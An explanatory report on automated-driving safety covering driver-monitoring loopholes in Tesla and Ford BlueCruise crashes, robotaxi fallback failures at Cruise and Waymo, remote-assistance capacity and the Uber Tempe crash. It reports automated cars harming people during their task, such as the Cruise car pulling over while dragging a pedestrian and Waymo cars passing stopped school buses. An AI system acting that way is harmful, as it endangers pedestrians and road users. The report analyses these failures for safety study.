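A torque sensor can detect a driver's hands on the steering wheel while the driver is doing something else. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US-101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot steering. Near an exit, the car moved left out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the main road and the exit ramp. It was no longer following another vehicle, so it sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier.

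According to the NTSB, the driver had been playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on. In the last minute before the crash, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds in total, but not in the final six. Autopilot's last prompt to hold the wheel had come more than 15 minutes earlier. The car measured attention only by detecting hands on the wheel, and by that measure he was fairly attentive until moments before the crash.

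In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB found that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring had contributed to it. The board also repeated a recommendation that six carmakers find a better way of checking attention than torque alone. It has since rated five of their responses acceptable and the sixth unacceptable.

### Tesla's recall and the review of it

Tesla tried to improve its monitoring in December 2023 with the software update for its two million recalled cars. But software can't add a camera, so in older cars without one, the system still had to infer the driver's attention from the steering wheel.

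When NHTSA opened its review of the remedy in April 2024, it cited crashes of cars that had already received the update. It also objected that owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and that drivers could easily reverse it. The crashes don't prove that the update failed, because it may have prevented others. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update.

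NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether it has reached one since.

### How Ford's system defined distraction

Ford's BlueCruise already used a camera, mounted on top of the steering column. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the car checked steering torque and the driver's gaze. Once the driver had switched on hands-free mode, it checked only gaze.

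Ford defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. After that, a driver looking at the instruments got a visual alert, followed three seconds later by a chime if they did not look back at the road. A driver looking anywhere else got the chime immediately. If the driver still did not look back, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, then braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

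In most cases, any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count. A driver could therefore spend 96% of the time looking away from the road and never get an alert, by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and then glancing up for 0.2 seconds.

Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or intoxication. A separate function checks for drowsiness based on how the driver steers, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering, which may be when a tired driver most needs it.

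### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 pm, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E through San Antonio, Texas, with Ford's BlueCruise system in hands-free mode. The car was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and a Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in its lane. The road was straight and lit, and the man had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The crash killed the Honda's driver and left the Ford's driver with minor injuries.

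Another driver had come upon the Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier and changed lanes in time. She did not recall any lights on it, but its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. The NTSB thinks at least some of its rear lights were on when the Ford hit it.

Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be impaired, and may have been unconscious. Police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. He told them he had been following directions to a charging station, and later told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

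The monitoring system alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. It then recorded where he looked during the last five seconds before the crash. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

| Where he looked | Duration | Distance covered | Distance left to the Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m | 120 m |
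| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 107 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 40 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m | 7 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | 0 m |

He looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, during which the car covered about 134 metres. Each look at the road restarted the count, so he got no further alert. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

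A look of 0.4 seconds can be enough to notice a hazard that a person is expecting. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), people could detect sudden hazards in road clips shorter than half a second, but they had reason to expect them because half of the clips contained one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people missed 57% of the hazards. Driving on a quiet motorway at night is much closer to the 1% condition.

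The driver also had to recognise that the Honda was not moving. With little traffic around, the main clue was how fast it seemed to grow as he approached. During his first look at the road, its apparent width would have increased by only about an eighth. When that look ended, the Honda was 107 metres away. At his speed, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 120 metres to stop. He could no longer have stopped in time, but he could have slowed down or changed lanes.

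The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, because the driver was distracted as a result of relying too much on BlueCruise. It said the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver's impairment. Above 65 mph, the cruise control would not have slowed for a stationary vehicle even if it had detected one.

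### Would a stricter timer have helped?

Euro NCAP requires an alert when the driver looks away from the road for three seconds. It also requires one when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. It added the five to eight seconds before each alert to the four seconds at the end. However, the look away that triggered the first alert began at least 34 seconds before the crash, so only about its last second falls within the 30. Counting only the time within those 30 seconds gives at least 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's limit.

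A system built to these rules would have alerted him at least two seconds earlier on both occasions. It might have alerted him again in the last five seconds before the impact, depending on where he looked in the three seconds before that. If he watched the road for two of those three seconds, the count would have restarted at zero, and his short looks at the screen would not have triggered another alert. If he didn't, the count might have reached ten before the impact, but possibly too late for him to act.

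The two-second reset also allows a lot of inattention. Read literally, Euro NCAP's rules would let a driver repeatedly look away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for 2 seconds without ever getting an alert. This driver would be looking away 59% of the time. That is much better than the 96% that Ford's timer allowed, and two seconds is long enough to notice most hazards, but a car at 75 mph travels nearly 100 metres in 2.9 seconds.

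### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The car was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars then struck a passing Toyota Corolla. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

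Two seconds before the crash, the Ford's sensors tracked a Hyundai Genesis ahead swerving around the stopped cars, but the system could not use this as a warning. The sensors first detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away. The software rated its confidence in this detection 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, which was too late to help.

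Speed made the crash harder for both the driver and the car to avoid. Because of the curve in the road, the Elantra was visible for only about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph, and the Genesis may have blocked some of that view. The car had a function that kept its cruise speed near the speed limit, but BlueCruise worked without it. The NTSB inferred that the function was off, because even its loosest setting would have held the car to 65 mph.

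The driver was almost certainly drunk. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of her serum, the liquid part of blood. Serum readings are higher than those for whole blood, so the NTSB divided that by 1.2 to get 0.105. It then added 0.01 to 0.025 for each hour since the crash, the rate at which a body typically eliminates alcohol, which gave 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but could not show when she had used it.

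The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol and distracted, probably by a phone. Cannabis may have worsened her impairment. The NTSB attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It also cited her speed and Ford's failure to make its speed control work properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

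NTSB (2026) said in its news release that overreliance had contributed to both crashes. The evidence is stronger in San Antonio, where a sober driver who knew the system looked at a screen instead of the road. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and going 27 mph over the limit, and she might well have hit the Elantra without any automation. Investigators could not interview her or establish how well she knew BlueCruise, and they inferred her overreliance partly from where she seemed to be holding a phone.

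### A phone in front of the windscreen

The Philadelphia driver had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded that she was looking at the windscreen and classed her as attentive, this time with high confidence. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before impact showed the bottom edge of a dark, rectangular object in her left hand, at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records ruled out a call or text message at that moment, but not the use of an app.

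In November 2024, investigators tested whether the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. They sat a man in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan and matched his position to the photograph. He then looked at a series of targets while they noted which zone the software assigned to each glance.

| What he looked at | Zone the software chose |
|---|---|
| Windscreen | Windscreen |
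| Points just below the windscreen, no phone in hand | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone in hand | Instruments |
| Phone held upright above the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways above the wheel | Windscreen |

The software estimated gaze direction fairly well, but it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held above the wheel, because both look in the same direction. The camera was on the steering column, below the phone, and could not capture what was between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

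The test used one man, three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver, in a parked car. It can't show how often drivers use phones this way or prove that she was reading hers, but it does show that she could have read it without getting an alert. It also suggests that gaze monitoring gives drivers who want to avoid alerts a reason to hold the phone up in front of the road, where it may also block their view.

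### What the rules require

Europe regulates driver monitoring much more closely than the United States does.

| Who sets the rule | What it covers | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Long looks away, repeated short ones and phone use | Carmakers that want a top safety rating |
| European Union | Gaze monitoring and distraction warnings, in both manual driving and partial automation | All new models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026 |
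| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | Accuracy of eye and head tracking, detection of a phone-shaped object, resistance to tricks such as a weight on the wheel | Nobody, but it publishes ratings |
| US government | No performance standard for driver monitoring | Nobody |

Euro NCAP's phone test includes phones held at the upper left and upper right of the steering wheel. As the NTSB describes it, the test may not cover a phone held directly above the middle of the wheel, so a car could pass and still have the weakness found in Philadelphia.

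The IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, soon after the two crashes, and gave 11 of 14 systems, including BlueCruise, its lowest grade. The NTSB's remark that BlueCruise compared well with its rivals is compatible with that grade, because most of the rivals also did badly. The NTSB also credits Ford with improving on systems that check only torque.

NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines for screens and other devices in cars recommend that no single look away from the road last more than two seconds. All three of the San Antonio driver's recorded looks at his screen were within that limit, so a limit on single looks can't replace a limit on the total time a driver spends looking away.

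After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a driver-monitoring standard with SAE International, the body that defines the automation levels, and then to make it mandatory. SAE never replied to the NTSB, and NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest. NHTSA said it could write a standard on its own and presented early results of its research that November.

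Rules on impaired driving are also late. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require all new cars to have technology that detects or prevents impaired driving, and to issue the final rule by November 2024. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. It expected to finish analysing them in November 2026 and had set no date for the rule.

### The NTSB's requests and the replies

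On 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) sent recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2 driving, and asked Ford to improve the monitoring in its new cars. In both cases, it wants systems that count repeated short looks away, detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time their alerts to keep looks away from the road as short as possible. It also repeated an earlier request for technology that stops or limits a car if its driver is drunk. Other recommendations cover crash data, emergency braking and speed.

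In its letters, the NTSB asked for a response within 90 days, a period that ended on 13 July. It can't compel any of the three recipients to act, and it is unclear whether they have replied. During the investigation, Ford defended its handling of stationary vehicles as consistent with the rest of the industry.

The recommendation to Ford covers only new vehicles. Counting repeated looks away might need only new software, in which case Ford could also update cars already on the road. Detecting a phone above the wheel is harder and probably requires a second camera, mounted higher up, because a camera below the phone can't see it.

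### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Even a perfect record of where drivers look would not show whether they are ready to act. In the Swedish test-track experiment of 2018, drivers who expected the car to act were looking at the dummy and had their hands on the wheel when they hit it, so a gaze alert could not have helped them. A drunk driver may also look straight ahead but react slowly or not at all.

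Carmakers could catch more distraction by alerting drivers sooner, but they would also interrupt more harmless looks away from the road, such as a long check of the mirrors before changing lanes. The NTSB cites a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues, in which drivers using a torque-based system got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers who hear so many warnings may learn to silence them without looking up, as the driver at Williston seems to have done, or may switch the system off.

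Drivers also adapt to what the car can do. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared two systems from the same manufacturer and found that people did considerably more unrelated tasks with the newer one, which steered for longer without interruption. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of three makes and found that the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Owners who were more comfortable also reported more distracting activities. Improvements in steering can therefore undo some of the benefit of monitoring drivers more effectively.

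The NTSB wants carmakers to design systems that keep drivers involved and so depend less on alerts. One way is for the system to hold the lane less precisely and let the driver steer against it with little effort. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that this improved drivers' engagement. But it works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so carmakers can't combine it with hands-free driving.

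How well monitoring works also depends on what the car does when the driver does not respond. If a BlueCruise driver has passed out, alerts will not help, and the car eventually brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. This prevents a crash at 75 mph, but it can leave a slow or stationary car on a motorway at night, where a driver approaching from behind may be looking at a screen.

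## Falling back safely when nobody is at the controls

A hands-free car that stops on a motorway because its driver has passed out still has someone in the driver's seat, but a driverless taxi may be carrying only passengers, or nobody. At Level 4, the car itself has to recognise that it has reached a limit, choose a fallback, and carry it out until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

### How a car can detect its own limits

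Engineers have four main ways to make a car detect a situation that its software can't handle. The table applies each one to a car whose software mistakes a stopped lorry for an overhead sign.

| Check | What it catches | Why it misses the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check | A road, speed or type of weather outside the written conditions | The road is on the approved map and the weather is clear |
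| Sensor self-test | A dirty lens, a dead radar, a camera out of alignment | Every sensor works |
| Confidence score | Objects that the software cannot classify with much certainty | The software rates "sign" at 99.99% |
| Detection of unfamiliar input | Images unlike those the software learned from | The image resembles thousands of signs |

A confident mistake passes all four checks. The confidence score offers the least protection, because the software that made the mistake also calculates the score. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, one in every 10,000 objects rated at 99.99% is misidentified, and no threshold can separate it from the other 9,999. Detecting unfamiliar input helps with strange scenes, but a dangerous scene can look ordinary.

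When a check fails, the car needs a fallback it can still carry out. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, ranked its cars' faults in five "degraded states".

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
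| 3 | A fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This scale matches the fallback to how well the car can still drive, but every state on it begins with a malfunction, so a car that misinterprets the scene without malfunctioning does not count as degraded.

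The term "minimal risk condition" is also misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the SAE standard defines it only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the lane but requires the car to move, which is safe only if it has an accurate picture of what is around it.

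### The Cruise collision, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

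Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. The company released a redacted version of Exponent's review along with a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The times below come from Exponent's review.

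| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph and recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| 5.8 | It entered a degraded state because one wheel was turning differently from the others |
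| 8.8 | It stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending partly on where on the car the impact had been. It inferred the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that supplied this position could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It treated a side impact as less serious than a frontal one, so it pulled the car over to the outermost lane.

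The car was already in the outermost lane, but it moved anyway because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. As a sensible precaution, the designers had made the car treat any small unidentified object as a person when choosing its response. This made no difference here because the car was wrong about where the woman was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car had requested a camera recalibration that morning, and technicians had cleaned the sensors and confirmed that the problem was gone. A self-test ended the dragging by luck, because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement and the software registered the uneven wheel speeds as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that there had been some kind of impact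 and would have investigated before driving on.

The first impact is more disputed. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided it by braking no later than 0.78 seconds beforehand, which was when the woman landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time, but this leaves no time for detecting her. His stronger criticism is that the car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, yet kept its speed when they collided. By Exponent's figure, braking at that point would have left about two seconds to spare. Exponent wrote that the car's impact with her might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

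California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October because, according to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and Cruise had not disclosed it at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so road testing alone would probably not have revealed the defect. The company later shut down its taxi service.

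Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car stay still until a remote staff member has looked at the scene. Cruise's remote centre connected to the car within five seconds, but the car had already started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis gave the designers a reason to get cars out of the way quickly.

### Waymo's stalled cars, 20 December 2025

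Two years later, Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, had the opposite problem. A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

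*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead gives nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A count of stoppages is more plausible, because Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so the average car stalled about twice.

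People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state utilities commission there had been a "small number of instances" of this kind. That is accurate as a count, but a count is a poor measure of the harm, since one blocked ambulance can lead to a death.

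Waymo also decided late to withdraw its fleet. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), an article on the mayor's text messages, reports that the company was still carrying passengers at 4 pm. At 5:46 pm the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine, and the company paused the service at 6 pm.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It is now sending its cars information about power cuts so that they make fewer requests when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. This removes a human check when other drivers are behaving unpredictably, although the check doesn't make anyone safer if it arrives many minutes late.

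Waiting for a person would have been a good rule after the Cruise collision. Collisions are rare, so a car that waits a few minutes after each one causes little disruption, and moving too soon may injure someone who is trapped. The rule worked badly at dark traffic lights because a city in a blackout has hundreds of them and each car meets one every few minutes, so repeated waiting disrupts traffic much more.

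### What remote staff can do, and for how many cars

Remote help comes in two forms. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a data link. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself while a person answers its queries or suggests a route. Waymo's "fleet response" staff answer such queries, according to the Reuters story *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

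Neither form of remote assistance can rescue a moving car from a sudden hazard. If a connection takes five seconds, as it did at Cruise, a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres before the remote worker sees anything. The worker then has to interpret video that may be delayed. Remote assistance is therefore useful mainly to a car that has already stopped safely.

The number of cars that one person can serve depends on how long each car drives between requests and how long a request takes. As an invented example, suppose ten people answer requests from 300 cars in one part of a city, and each answer takes a minute. On a normal day, each car drives for two hours between requests. One person could serve up to 121 cars, because each car needs one minute of help in every 121, so the ten staff are idle most of the time.

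Now the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The 300 cars would send about 27 requests a minute if they got immediate answers, but the staff can answer only ten. The number of stopped cars grows until it reaches 200, when the 100 still moving send only ten requests a minute. Because the staff release ten cars a minute, each stop then lasts 20 minutes.

| Illustrative case, 300 cars | Staff | Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
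|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 2 hours | 2 or 3 | 1 minute |
| Power cut | 10 | 10 minutes | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 | 10 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Power cut, three times the staff | 30 | 10 minutes | About 30 | Just over 1 minute |
| Power cut, fewer requests | 10 | 1 hour | About 5 | 1 minute |

During the power cut, one person can serve only 11 cars. A company that sets its staffing by ordinary days assumes that cars run into trouble independently, but a blackout causes trouble for all of them at once. The company can keep extra staff on call, reduce the number of requests, as Waymo chose to do, or take cars off the road before a queue forms.

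The example is also too optimistic because it treats every request as separate. After the San Francisco outage, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may clear a car that cannot move until they have dealt with the one in front.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing standards for remote drivers.

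### School buses, crowds and floods

When traffic lights go dark, the car at least sends a request, but Waymo's cars have also broken a rule without detecting any problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. Waymo recalled its software that December. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cars kept passing its buses even after an update meant to prevent this, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

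The school-bus cases are more worrying than the stalled cars. A stalled car is a visible nuisance, and the company learns of it within minutes. But a car that passes a school bus and drives on sends no request to the queue, so the company may find out only if the bus has a camera or somebody complains.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars had disrupted emergency responders and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The article also acknowledges that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human drivers. After Waymo cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July in 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

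On 18 November a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through and caused traffic jams before the company suspended its service. The day before, state regulators had barred Waymo from California's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), published by the local news site Focal News.

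The blackout, the holiday crowds and the flood each affected many cars at once. Separate ODD checks by each car handle such events badly, because a car may detect the water only when the car is already in the flooded street. The operator can see the wider situation sooner. Forecasters usually give some warning of a storm, and a company could agree with the city in advance on the conditions for withdrawing its fleet.

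### Supervising ships from shore

Shipping companies are testing a similar arrangement, with operators on shore. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, draw on 100 studies of autonomous ships. They distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator steps in only when necessary. Some supervisors follow the ship's data and decide for themselves whether to take over. Others stand by until the system alerts them to step in, so they depend on the ship to detect its own limits.

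The operator of a ship in open water often has more time to respond than the operator of a car. The Royal Majesty was off course for more than a day before it ran aground. But a ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current, and it can anchor only in shallow enough water. A recovery crew also can't reach it in ten minutes, as Cruise's did in San Francisco. For a ship, the minimal risk condition may be to hold its position under power or to keep sailing slowly, and both require working machinery and accurate knowledge of the ship's position.

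The review also finds that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Moving the operator ashore therefore does not solve the handover problem, and it removes some cues, such as the ship's motion. Even in the most automated of the International Maritime Organization's four categories, people on shore monitor the ship and act as a backup.

### What removing the supervisor changes

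The best argument for removing the driver is that it ends the problems described in the last few sections. There is no driver to grow complacent, lose track of the mode or pick up a phone, and no tired person has to take over in ten seconds. Companies also cite their cars' crash rates, which must be compared carefully with those of human drivers.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its supervisors too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. Even a supervisor who wasn't watching the road could have felt the car run over something and pressed the brake. A supervisor might not have prevented the first impact, because someone with little to do might have been looking at a phone, as Uber's test operator was at Tempe.

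When there is no supervisor in the car, the people who rely on the machine are further from the road. Remote staff who answer the same question hundreds of times a day, nearly always with "yes", have little reason to keep looking closely at the video. Designers have to choose a response to each kind of collision long before it happens, and they may misjudge what can happen. Some Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect that the car should have tracked the woman through the first collision.

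Regulators rely in turn on what the company tells them. The law firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. It concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. It also concluded that nobody at the meeting with the Department of Motor Vehicles had pointed out the dragging. The department learned of it from another agency.

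Regulators could rely less on such accounts if they tested the fallback before letting a company remove the supervisor. Koopman told Reuters that, after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. A company could simulate a power cut in which a third of its fleet requests help at once, and measure how long the cars block the road. It could also put a dummy under a car on a test track and check that the car stays still.

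## Finding the cause of an accident and weighing the overall record

Tests like these will not catch every failure, so someone will still have to work out why accidents happen. The easiest explanation is that a person failed to step in. If that person's job was to handle whatever the machine could not, this explanation is nearly always true, but it does little to help prevent the next accident.

### Five questions, starting with the machine

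An investigator can get further by asking five questions in order.

| Question | Evidence | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| What could the machine sense? | Sensor logs, camera images, tests of the same model | Blaming software for missing something that no sensor could detect |
| What did it do? | Times of mode changes, commands, alerts and faults | Taking the driver's or the company's word for which mode was on |
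| What could the person know? | Displays, manuals, training, lines of sight | Judging people by facts that emerged later |
| How much time was there? | Speed, distance, the moment each cue appeared | Assuming that a visible hazard was an avoidable one |
| Who chose that arrangement? | Design documents, staffing decisions, permits | Stopping at the last person to touch the controls |

The order is useful because the earlier answers limit the later ones. For example, investigators can't work out how much time a driver had without knowing when the first cue appeared. The last question matters even when the person clearly did something wrong, because somebody decided what would happen if they did. An accident can also have several causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented it, so it makes sense to keep looking after finding one.

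### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing an automated driving system on a modified Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove a mapped 11-mile loop by itself while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. At 9:58 pm it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

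| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Nowhere in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
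| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore could not determine that she was moving across the road, and either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A simpler program that extended the line of her last few positions, without classifying her, would probably have predicted her path better.

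The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. Nothing alerted the operator that the wait had begun. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

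Even without the wait, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because Uber had also capped its braking at 7 metres per second squared and let the braking build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. It mattered more that Uber's software had failed to predict her path during the previous four seconds and that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake.

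The factory brake was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its brake prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, also drove a real XC90 at a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed greatly. The conflict between the systems was solvable, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and left the Volvo brake on.

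The operator had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

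The operator would have had time to act. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the crash, 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of Herzberg. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour as the crash found that a person could see much further than the car's camera had recorded. Herzberg appears in the video only two seconds before impact, and the operator told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station.

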